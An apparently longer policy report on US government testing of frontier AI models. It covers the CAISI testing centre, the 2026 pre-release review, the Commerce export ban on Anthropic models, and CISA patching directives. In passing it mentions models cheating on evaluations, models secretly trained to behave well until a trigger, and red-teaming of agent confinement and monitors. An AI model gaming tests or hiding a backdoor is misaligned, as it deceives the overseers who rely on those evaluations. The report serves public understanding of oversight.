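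Governments have a further reason to test models on their own, which is that they can compare the results. No two banks have the same network, so a red team's success at one reveals little about the other. But a tester can give identical tasks to any number of models. The US testing centre and its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute, did this in July 2026 with Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives the results of two tests:

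| Test | GLM-5.2 (China) | Kimi K3 (China) | Strongest US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for writing attacks on 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code engine | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Average progress through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network | Step 11 | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |

In one of ten attempts, Kimi K3 completed the simulated attack, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. This result is more useful than any single company's red-team report to officials deciding how worried to be about a new Chinese model. But the simulated network had no active defenders and was designed with a path to the end, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The test ranks models well but is a poor guide to what would happen at a real bank, and critics say much the same about model tests in general.

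Comparisons also depend on valid scores, and models can cheat on tests of this kind, as staff of the US centre have described on NIST's *CAISI Research Blog*. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies such tests, warned in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) that testers who check only whether an AI agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake it made on the way.

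Recent federal guidance has moved closer to the critics' position. On 16 October 2026 the testing centre, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test AI agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that these include red-teaming the controls that confine an agent and the monitors that watch it. The agencies recommend using both people and AI systems as attackers, but using AI only where a stray action could not damage critical systems. The guidance extends red-teaming from the model to what surrounds it, but still does not cover the clerk.

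### Why passing a red-team test does not prove safety

Spelda and Stritecky (2025) argue in *Security practices in AI development* that no amount of red-teaming, narrow or broad, can guarantee a model's safety. They start from ordinary software, where a program with 50 independent yes-or-no branches has 2^50 possible paths, about 1.1 × 10^15, which would take about 36 years to check at a million paths a second. Testers therefore check a sample and predict the rest, relying on assumptions about errors they have not seen. The number of possible prompts to a language model is vastly larger than the number of paths in such a program.

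If a red team tests a model on 3,000 randomly chosen real user requests and finds no failures, it can be 95% confident that the model fails on fewer than about one such request in 1,000. A service with ten million requests a day could still fail up to 10,000 times daily. The calculation also does not cover attackers, who look for unusual requests because the usual ones do not work, or a model that someone has secretly trained to behave well until it meets a particular trigger.

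The problem is worse for models whose weights anyone can download. Spelda and Stritecky cite an experiment in which fewer than 100 additional training examples were enough to undo a model's safety training. A red-team report that finds no problems in such a model applies only to the version the team tested.

Spelda and Stritecky conclude that companies use their testing routines to calm public unease about a gap that the tests cannot close, and they name the 2023 order among the policies that required guarantees. The order's title refers to "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, but the order only required companies to report test results. Their argument is a strong objection to treating a passed test as proof of safety, but not to testing for flaws, which works whenever a team finds one that the developer can address.

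### The federal testing centre from Biden to Trump

The centre began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and in August 2024 it signed voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements were separate from the order's reporting duty, so they did not lapse when Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The change of president did affect what the institute looked for. Staff were told to prioritize reducing "ideological bias" in the systems they tested, according to a Wired report described in Capacity's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'*. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* quotes him as saying that "Innovators will no longer be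 limited by these standards," although the institute had never had the power to limit anyone.

The new task list focused on cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and hidden backdoors in foreign models. Discriminatory outputs, which the 2023 order had expressly counted as flaws, were no longer among the priorities. Testing still covered some political content, because the AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the centre to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship.

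The centre expanded its testing with companies after it was renamed. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match Trump's policies. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with weakened safeguards or none, so that testers could measure what a model can do rather than how often it refuses. Experts from several agencies contributed to the tests, and the agreements allowed testing in classified settings.

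Meanwhile, the centre's position in Washington was weakening. In April the White House forced out the centre's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes this partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. Before the end of May, the announcement of the three new agreements disappeared from the department's website. White House officials had it removed while they completed the 2026 order, according to a Wall Street Journal story that the Hindustan Times republished as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

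### What the centre stopped publishing

The same Journal story reported that, a week after Trump signed the 2026 order, administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told the centre to stop publishing model assessments while agencies put the order into effect. The Journal relied on unnamed "people familiar with the matter", and the White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the instruction. Some of those people described a struggle over control, in which officials inside the administration resented that the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing. The order had made an NSA-led classified benchmark the core of the government's cyber testing, and analysts doubted that security agencies would share findings as a civilian office had.

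Testing inside government continued, and publication did not stop completely, despite what officials had said in June. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published on 17 July, covers a Chinese open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download. The testers judged it probably the most capable model of that kind at its release. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 followed six days later, and NIST updated it in August. Either the request did not cover Chinese models or the White House made exceptions, but nobody in the administration has publicly explained which.

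Citing press reports, Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August that the centre's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer included results on propaganda and censorship. Trump's action plan had told the centre to publish such results "as appropriate". Khanna asked Lutnick to justify the block on assessments, the removal of the agreements from the website and the departures of two directors.

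In November the Associated Press reported that the centre had "stopped publishing its research". That is too broad, because the October practices on AI incidents were published under the centre's name, and in early December NIST was inviting comments on the centre's draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from a model's help. The description fits assessments of particular models better. The Kimi K3 report is the latest one in NIST's news list of early December, but the list omits the GLM-5.2 report, so later reports may also be missing.

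The halt matters more to outsiders than to developers, who can still receive the centre's findings on their own models in private. A hospital choosing a model for its own servers loses an independent comparison, and researchers lose the chance to check the government's methods. The private findings may also have little effect on government decisions. When Commerce blocked Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for nearly three weeks in June 2026, the centre had apparently tested the technology days earlier. According to Transformer, the centre's evaluations had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a contest between presidential advisers and business leaders.

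### Who the centre's staff answer to

Burns's successor, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He resigned in July after three months, and the administration gave no reason (NDTV, *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The centre still had no permanent director in November. By then it had its third name in three years, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), whose wording follows Trump's September order.

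On 12 October The Information, a technology news site, reported a plan to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official blamed poor coordination with Commerce, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. On 8 November the Associated Press described a looser arrangement in which, according to two former officials, the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both accounts rely on anonymous sources, and both describe the centre's officials moving closer to the White House.

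Critics fear that the White House could alter or bury findings that embarrass the technology industry. Others think that closeness to the president might bring the centre attention and money. Both outcomes are plausible. A published assessment would let outsiders judge which is happening, because a softened conclusion is easier to spot when the scores appear beside it.

### The UK institute as a comparison

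The UK AI Security Institute does similar work, although it has no regulatory powers and its government has issued no equivalent of the American orders. The main difference is its larger budget. Transformer puts the US centre's 2026 funding at about $15 million, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a $10 million loan spread over two years, and says the British institute receives almost six times as much. The Associated Press counts only the $10 million from Congress and calls it about one-eighth of the British budget. Both ratios imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million a year.

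The British institute also has more than three times the staff, by Transformer's count. Its funding advantage is larger still, so it can spend more per employee, up to nearly twice as much. That can mean better-paid specialists or more computing time for each evaluation.

The British institute's results are also more visible than the American centre's. When developers release a major model, they publish a system card describing how they tested it and what risks remain. Transformer found that the cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable all listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American centre. The American centre may have reported flaws that the cards left out, either because it tested for them in classified settings or because a company chose not to mention them, and a couple of documents from mid-2026 are a small sample. Still,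 Anthropic and OpenAI both had long-standing agreements with the American centre, so lack of access is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

More money for the centre is one of the few things the administration and its critics partly agree on. Kratsios told lawmakers in January 2026 that the centre would benefit from more resources, and Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, said it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026). In June, a House committee took up a bill that would write the centre into law, but with no more than $20 million, because a procedural rule capped the amount.

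### Did companies test more or less after January 2025?

The available evidence shows that pre-release testing continued at the leading companies, but not whether it increased or decreased. The mid-2026 system cards, published about a year and a half after Trump revoked the order, describe flaws that outside testers found. Over the same period, the number of developers with government agreements rose from two to at least five, which is good evidence that government testers gained wider access. However, there is no earlier count to compare with the figure of 40 evaluations, and that figure doesn't measure the work of the companies' own red teams.

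A trend in red-teaming would be hard to measure even with every system card. Majumdar and colleagues note that the field has no agreed scope, structure or criteria for red-teaming. One company might have a program generate a million attack prompts overnight, while another pays 50 specialists for a month. The first could report far more attempts even if it learned less.

Crediting any change to an order would be harder still. Companies were red-teaming before Biden signed his, and the largest public exercise up to that time took place more than two months earlier, at the hacker conference DEF CON in August 2023. The order required no tests, and the answers to its only survey remain secret. After January 2025, models became much better at cyberattacks, which gave developers their own reasons to look for dangerous abilities, and the European Union began to require outside evaluation of some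 models. If companies did test more in 2026, either development could explain it better than the order, which was no longer in force.

The outside audits promised in the Accord may leave a clearer record, especially if the signatories also meet regularly to set common standards, as CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports they agreed to do. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a nonprofit that works on technology and civil rights, asked in the Associated Press story what role government testing plays if the largest companies also hire their own evaluators. One answer is that a company can restrict or dismiss an evaluator it has hired. It can also turn away government testers, whose access is voluntary, but it cannot replace them with more lenient ones.

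## How does the 2026 pre-release review work, and how voluntary is it?

The review that Trump's 2026 order created is legally voluntary. A developer can release a powerful AI model without first showing it to the government, and the order sets no penalty for doing so. But ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used an older export-control power to make Anthropic withdraw two models that customers were already using. No leading developer has publicly turned the government down since.

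### What section 3 asks for

Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to build the review, in consultation with several White House offices and NIST. The agencies had to develop a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests that measures a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". It might resemble public tests of the same ability, such as the 32-step simulated attack on a company network that government testers set for Kimi K3. The agencies also had to choose the level of ability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

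The NSA director decides whether a model has reached that level, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the director of CISA. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer has no right to see even its own model's results. By itself, the designation only makes the model eligible for early government access, which the developer can offer or refuse.

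That access lasts up to 30 days. In the Federal Register text, the period comes before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", a selected group that gets it before everyone else, though news reports often describe it as a month before public release. Suppose a company plans to release a new model to its partners on 17 September and to the public on 1 October. If officials use the full 30 days, the company must hand the model over by 18 August, about six weeks before the public launch.

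The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. The aim is to give defenders a head start. A company that writes software for power stations, for instance, could use the model to find and fix flaws in its code before attackers have access to the same model. The arrangement also gives officials a say in choosing the developer's first customers. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that this could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

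The order left many details to the agencies, including the rules on confidentiality, insider risk and intellectual property. The Congressional Research Service noted that holding sensitive details of advanced models in federal systems could make those systems a target for attackers. It also expected participants to face more probing questions about their models' architecture, training data and red-team results. The order also does not settle what happens when the 30 days run out. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) proposes that the developer then be free to release the model unless the government names a legal power to stop it.

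### Planning a release around a secret threshold

Under the 2023 order, a developer could work out before training whether its model would qualify. The 2026 order uses a classified test of ability, so developers can no longer do this. A developer can ask officials whether a model under development qualifies, but the order sets no deadline for their answer. Its engineers can also run their own hacking tests, but they don't know which tests the government uses or what score makes a model qualify.

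The answer may also come late, because a model can gain much of its ability in the last stages of training, as Kaplan's figures for three Claude models showed. An early version might fall below the threshold and the finished one above it, so a cautious developer would leave at least a month free before every major release. Corporate customers would also have to allow for the delay, which could affect release cycles and suppliers' product plans, according to TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review*.

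A capability test is still the better measure of danger. It is also harder to game, because a developer that does not know the threshold cannot train a model to score just below it.

De Mooy suggests that officials could keep most of both advantages by publishing a rough screen for AI models, such as a list of hacking abilities that trigger a review, and classifying only the detailed tests. Developers would then know roughly whether a model would be reviewed. US export rules have taken a similar approach for decades, with published technical limits, such as the length of encryption keys, and secret assessment methods. The agencies would have to update the screen often, though, because models improve quickly.

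### How 90 days became 30

The order began as a response to Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a preview of which found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers in April 2026. According to Tom's Hardware, officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on a planned order, and an early unsigned draft would reportedly have made government review mandatory. A later draft made the review voluntary, and some companies wanted it to last only about 14 days, according to unnamed sources in a story that The Portland Medium carried.

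The draft that Trump was due to sign in May allowed 90 days. He postponed the White House ceremony because he worried that the policy could weaken America's technological lead, O'Brien reported for the Associated Press. The decision followed a split among his advisers. Mint reports that David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, persuaded Trump to drop the order in a last-minute call, which surprised chief of staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. A White House team had spent months negotiating the text, and Bessent feared that AI-led cyberattacks could severely disrupt the banking system.

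Trump signed a version with a 30-day period less than two weeks after the postponement. The clauses on defending federal systems and on the Treasury's clearinghouse barely changed between the May draft, which Gizmodo published, and the signed order. That suggests the dispute was mostly about model review.

The cut from 90 days to 30 matters because these companies work quickly. A 90-day review of GPT-5.6 starting on 26 June, the day OpenAI first gave it to selected customers, would have ended on 24 September. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that OpenAI had already submitted its successor, GPT-6 Astra, to the government by 10 September. But 30 days may not be long enough for testers to find every risk, which the Congressional Research Service listed among the possible gaps in the scheme.

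### Commerce makes Anthropic withdraw two models

On 12 June, Anthropic received a directive barring foreign nationals from its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company complied by switching both models off for all its customers. It presumably had no reliable way to check every user's citizenship. Its other models stayed available.

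The letter did not detail the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, which in this case amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the government gave only spoken evidence, and that the demonstration exposed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, and the government has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot judge who was right.

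Anthropic also said that testers, including the US government, spent thousands of hours in total testing Fable's safeguards before launch. This cooperation did not protect the company from a ban after the release.

The government did not publish the directive either, so its legal basis is partly guesswork. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) cites a US official confirming that Commerce sent it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely authority. Under that act, Commerce can tell a company privately, by letter, that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve weapons of mass destruction. It has often sent such letters to chip exporters about particular Chinese buyers, but a letter covering every foreigner in the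 world was unprecedented. It is also hard to connect a technique for finding minor software flaws with weapons of mass destruction, although Commerce may have relied on evidence or powers that it did not reveal.

Commerce lifted the controls in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic return Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers but left the restrictions on Fable in place (Fortune, 2026). On 30 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export either model, in a letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Access returned the next day. Some accounts say the ban lasted 18 days, counting to the letter, and others say 19, counting to the return of service.

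Anthropic had agreed to strengthen its safeguards and cooperate more with the government, according to MeriTalk. As a result, the version of Fable that customers got back would hand some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, to the less capable Opus 4.8 (RANE, 2026). Businesses also learned that a government decision could cut off a supplier without warning. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls to check AI users' nationality, a security task that most of them did not have before 12 June.

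### OpenAI holds back GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were still offline, two White House offices, those of the national cyber director and the science adviser, asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. The offices cited no law, and OpenAI described its participation as voluntary.

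The preview began on 26 June with 20 partners. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). The partners used the model through OpenAI's programming interface and its coding tool, Codex, while ordinary ChatGPT users did not yet have access. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 broadly on 9 July, so the restriction lasted 13 days.

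OpenAI agreed to the request but complained in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process keeps the best tools from users and cyber defenders and should not become "the long-term default". It accepted the delay as "the strongest path to broader availability" while the government worked out a repeatable process. That wording implies OpenAI expected that refusing would make a broad release slower or riskier. It doesn't prove that anyone threatened the company, though Commerce had by then shown what it could do to a competitor.

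The preview's value to defenders depended on what the partners could do in under two weeks. A software company can find and fix a flaw in that time, but a water utility that can install fixes only when its pumps stop benefits much less, even if it is a partner.

### The framework that invited companies saw

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August White House staff went through the framework with invited companies, including those three, Meta and Nvidia. The companies agreed to the arrangement, Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), the White House decided not to publish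 the text, which left other companies, researchers and allied governments guessing about its contents.

Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people briefed on those meetings, who described it to Axios for *Scoop* (2026). The table compares their account with the order.

| Point | In the order | Reported from the briefings | Still unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above a classified level of cyber ability | Closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks | What "state-of-the-art" and "national security risk" mean |
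| Timing | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Officials want models as close to release as possible | When the 30 days start, and whether officials can extend them |
| Protection of the model | Rules on confidentiality, insider risk and intellectual property | High-security storage, detailed access logs, limits on employees' access | Whose employees |
| Reviewers | The NSA director designates models | Officials from several offices | Who decides if they disagree |
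| Trusted partners | Developer and government choose together | Nothing | The criteria, and whether foreign governments qualify |

Excluding open models narrows the order considerably. The developer of an open model cannot recall it if someone finds a dangerous ability after release. Reviewing an open model before release would therefore be more useful than reviewing a closed one like Fable, which Anthropic could switch off within hours. Yet the framework reportedly states that nothing in it should restrict open models after release. The strongest open models come from Chinese companies that would be unlikely to submit them to the NSA anyway, but the exclusion also covers American models.

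The limits on employees are harder to interpret. Nolan took them to apply to the developer's own staff, which would address a gap, since companies often use powerful models internally before release. But the order calls for protection against insider risk when the government has access to a model, so the clause may be meant to stop officials from leaking it. Nolan's reading would keep a developer from using its best model for a month, while the other would give it some assurance that nobody will steal the model.

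### What the open-records lawsuit revealed

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, asked for the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, the US open-records law. On 1 September it sued the office of the national cyber director, the White House science office, Commerce and the Treasury (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The group wanted a court to order disclosure by 30 September. Instead, the two sides reached an agreement that month, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request. It still asked for the framework, the documents naming the trusted partners, the legal authority for the scheme and the terms for joining Gold Eagle, the Treasury-led clearinghouse for software flaws.

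On 30 October the government answered that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none of them. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* described this as a refusal despite the September agreement. The government still had to list the records it was withholding, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises that list.

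The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. In another 28 records, mostly emails, the government told AI companies which trusted partners it had cleared for early access to a covered model. These records run from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were approving partners five weeks before the framework was finished. The government said the names came from confidential customer lists it had received for national security purposes. The trusted partners therefore seem to be existing customers of the large AI developers, and a hospital or utility that is not a customer may have no obvious way to become a trusted partner.

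The only record the government identified as covering the scheme's legal authority was a 24 May draft of the executive order, with discussion between the cyber director's office and the Justice Department's legal advisers. A voluntary scheme needs little legal authority, but this would be a weak legal basis if officials ever treated the review as compulsory.

In August, a White House official defended the decision not to publish the framework by telling Axios that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". That seems at odds with the government's decision in October to withhold the framework partly under an exemption for properly classified information. Some of the text may be classified and some not, or officials may have classified it later. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the exemptions by early November.

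### Reviews since August

The best-documented case is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the company's first model to reach the "critical" level of cyber ability on its own scale. Altman confirmed that the administration had reviewed Astra and that the process was not mandatory, adding, "But we of course did it," according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*. OpenAI then released the model to vetted business users first, with safeguards that blocked its most advanced hacking abilities. Altman said the release had taken longer than he hoped, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 astra model with cyber guardrails*. The review may have contributed to the delay, but so may OpenAI's decision in August to pause some internal work on Astra to add stricter safeguards.

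Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to a group of US organisations and was coordinating with the government to extend access. It did not give the model to the UK AI Security Institute. The national cyber director's office had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with the British institute until American testers had examined them, according to a Politico report relayed by the Greek site enikos.gr in *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*. A senior US official described this as the policy for every new frontier model. The policy is consistent with the order, which puts the US government ahead of "other" partners, but it could deprive the companies of findings from the British institute, the better-funded of the two government testing bodies. The British institute did test Astra before its release.

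### Is it a licence in practice?

Critics from different camps have said the review amounts to licensing or regulation. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration was building a "de facto licensing regime" that would be more arbitrary than Biden's rules. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, uses almost the same label. In its complaint, Protect Democracy calls the review a "secret de facto regulatory regime", quoted in Berg (2026), *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*.

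Unlike a licence, the framework on paper neither requires companies to get permission nor penalises them for going without it, so the argument over how voluntary it is concerns incentives. A law firm's analysis, Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity*, suggests that the review may become mandatory in practice because a company that stays out risks damage to its reputation and attention from national security officials. De Mooy similarly thinks the companies calculated that resisting would be worse for them than complying.

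The Anthropic ban is the critics' strongest evidence, but it was not a punishment for refusing a review. The company had cooperated with government testers, and the framework did not yet exist. The ban showed that the government can impose an actual licence requirement on a model after release, with only a private letter and without relying on section 3. The order's ban on licensing did not prevent this because it limits only how agencies may interpret section 3. A developer that knows this has good reason to ask officials for their objections before launch.

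The outcomes so far are milder than the word "licence" suggests. The restriction on GPT-5.6 ended in less than half of the 30 days that the order allows, and there is no public record of the government using the framework to block a model. No leading developer has yet tested the scheme by releasing a highly capable closed model without a review. Until one does, the scheme is best described as voluntary, although the largest companies feel unable to refuse.

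Such a scheme is in one respect worse for a developer than a licensing law, under which an applicant can usually expect a deadline, written reasons and a route of appeal. De Mooy found none of these in what is known of the review. Anthropic, which suffered most, wants officials to be able to block unsafe models under a statute with a transparent process grounded in technical facts.

### Does it help the largest companies?

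More than 25 organisations from the left and right argued, in a letter asking the White House to publish the framework, that secrecy gives an advantage to the companies that have read the rules (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google helped to shape those rules, while a developer just behind the leaders does not know whether its next model will qualify, what security it would need to offer, or how long to allow.

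But the burden of the review falls mainly on those same companies. Firms with less advanced systems will probably stay outside it, and developers of open models can launch without waiting. Some of them told Nolan that customers might still prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. That is plausible for a bank's purchasing department, which likes to have documentation. But the government publishes no list of reviewed models, so for now a seller can only describe its own review. Nobody has shown that the framework has shifted sales in either direction.

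The list of trusted partners gives a more concrete advantage. De Mooy put it at roughly 100 organisations in early August, with no published criteria. A security company on the list can sell services based on a new model for weeks before competitors that are not on it can try the model. Publishing the criteria would largely answer this complaint without revealing anything about the NSA's tests.

### The case for secrecy and speed

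The government has a good argument for keeping its benchmark secret. Foreign attackers could learn from the tests which abilities worry the NSA, and a developer that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them. Withholding the partners' names is also defensible, because the names come from companies' confidential customer lists and attackers could use them to learn who has early access to the most powerful hacking tools.

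These arguments are much weaker for the framework. The order classified the benchmarking process but did not require the framework to be secret. The press reported the framework's main points on the day White House staff went through it with the invited companies. Congress and the public could see the rules on timing, eligibility and appeals without learning anything about the tests. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman who wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier models, told Nolan that such work should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus". The NSA's expertise is a reason to let it run the tests, but not to keep the procedure secret.

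The stronger argument for the scheme is its speed. Mythos showed in April that models could find serious flaws faster than most organisations can fix them, and the order told agencies to build a review within 60 days while Congress was still debating bills. The software industry's main lobby group, the Business Software Alliance, welcomed a voluntary, phased approach that puts critical infrastructure first, according to TechTarget. A Commerce spokesman also pointed to speed when discussing the Anthropic ban, telling Fortune that the department had safeguarded security and American leadership "in just two weeks".

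Commerce imposed the ban in one evening, cutting off Anthropic's customers without explaining its concern in writing, but then took 18 days to agree on terms for lifting the controls. A written explanation on the first day might have shortened the talks.

A quick, informal process also depends heavily on the people who run it. Cairncross, the national cyber director who put the order into effect, left in November. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* reported that his successor is Kirsten Davies, the Defense Department's chief information officer and a former head of cybersecurity at large companies. She may well run better reviews than he did, but with no published rules, a developer planning its next release has to ask her office how the process now works.

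## Do binding directives make agencies fix flaws faster?

Binding directives probably do make agencies fix flaws faster, although agencies still miss many of the deadlines. The best measurement comes from *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024), which used the security company Bitsight's internet scans for faulty software to compare US federal agencies with organisations that CISA cannot command. The agencies fixed flaws by CISA's deadlines about 15 percentage points more often. Evidence this direct exists for few other government instruments. Outsiders can often tell from a server's replies whether it still runs a faulty version of a program, but they cannot measure how thoroughly a company red-teams its models.

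### The catalogue of exploited flaws

CISA has long judged directives by how long flaws stay open. Assessing its own programme in *BOD 19-02*, it credited a 2015 directive with "a significant improvement" in how agency teams dealt with critical flaws more than 30 days old.

On 3 November 2021 CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 22-01, which prioritised flaws according to what attackers were doing. Researchers publish tens of thousands of new software flaws a year, and CISA had found that attackers were using less than 4% of all known flaws. It therefore started a public list, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue. To be listed, a flaw needs an official identifier, an available remedy and verified evidence that attackers have tried to use it. The catalogue had 1,364 entries by July 2025, according to *I Can't Patch My OT Systems!* (2025).

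Under CISA's *BOD 22-01*, agencies had 60 days to update their procedures and then had to fix each flaw in CISA's catalogue by the deadline CISA set. According to *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (2025), the deadline was usually two to three weeks, and the catalogue's main weakness is that it lists a flaw only after attackers have used it. Agencies had to report their progress, but CISA did not penalise those that missed a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

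### Repair times inside and outside government

Bitsight's data cover more than a million organisations worldwide, most of them not bound by CISA's directives. Half of the detected flaws in CISA's catalogue were fixed within 174 days, compared with 621 days for other flaws. Listing does not explain the whole difference, because nearly 60% of the listed flaws were critical, compared with 30% of the others. When Edwards compared only critical flaws, organisations fixed the listed ones 2.6 times faster. Among medium-severity flaws, listing made almost no difference. Attackers were also exploiting the listed flaws, which gave organisations a reason to fix them quickly even without a government list.

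The comparison between federal agencies and other organisations is better evidence, because both groups faced the same flaws and could see the same deadlines, but only the agencies had to meet them. Of the critical flaws with a one-week deadline, agencies fixed 53.6% in time and other organisations 34.2%. The average gap was about 15 percentage points, which Bitsight advertised as 63%, the relative difference.

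Some of that gap may be due to agency size rather than the directive, since larger organisations fix flaws faster and federal agencies tend to be large. But many companies use the catalogue too, so the gap may understate what CISA achieved by publishing it.

The scans also covered only about a fifth of the catalogue, and only flaws visible from the internet, so they provide little evidence about office laptops or internal databases. For at least one flaw, Bitsight began looking too late to see a repair made on time, so the overall figure of 40% of deadlines met is probably somewhat too low.

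More recent figures are worse. *After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026) takes them from Verizon's annual data breach report, which drew on more than a billion detection records. Organisations fully fixed 26% of the catalogue's flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 to 43 days, and the share of flaws that nobody had begun to fix rose from 12% to 16%. These medians can't be compared with Bitsight's 174 days, because Bitsight's method also counts flaws that remain open.

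Verizon's sample is not limited to federal agencies, so the decline does not show that the directive failed. Qualys, a security company that contributed to Verizon's report, found that its customers still closed flaws in a median of nine days, but the number of listed flaws on their systems grew by 78%, and they closed a smaller share of them. A deadline can change which flaws a team fixes first without adding staff hours.

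### What CISA changed in June 2026

CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04 on 10 June 2026, eight days after Trump signed the 2026 order. The directive replaced the 2021 directive and kept its catalogue. Officials had already discussed the new directive's central idea, three-day deadlines for some listed flaws, in May, according to ExecutiveGov, and reports about Claude Mythos had intensified those talks.

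CISA says attackers' use of AI "may further narrow the time defenders have to react" after a software maker releases a patch (CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026)). A patch shows attackers which code was faulty, and a model that reads code quickly can help them use that information to build an attack. AI also finds more flaws for defenders to deal with. In response, CISA shortened the deadlines for a few flaws and relaxed them for most.

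Agencies must now ask four questions about each flaw. Can strangers reach the affected machine over a public network? Is the flaw in the catalogue? Can attackers automate every step, from finding a target to breaking in? Does a successful attack give total or only partial control of the system?

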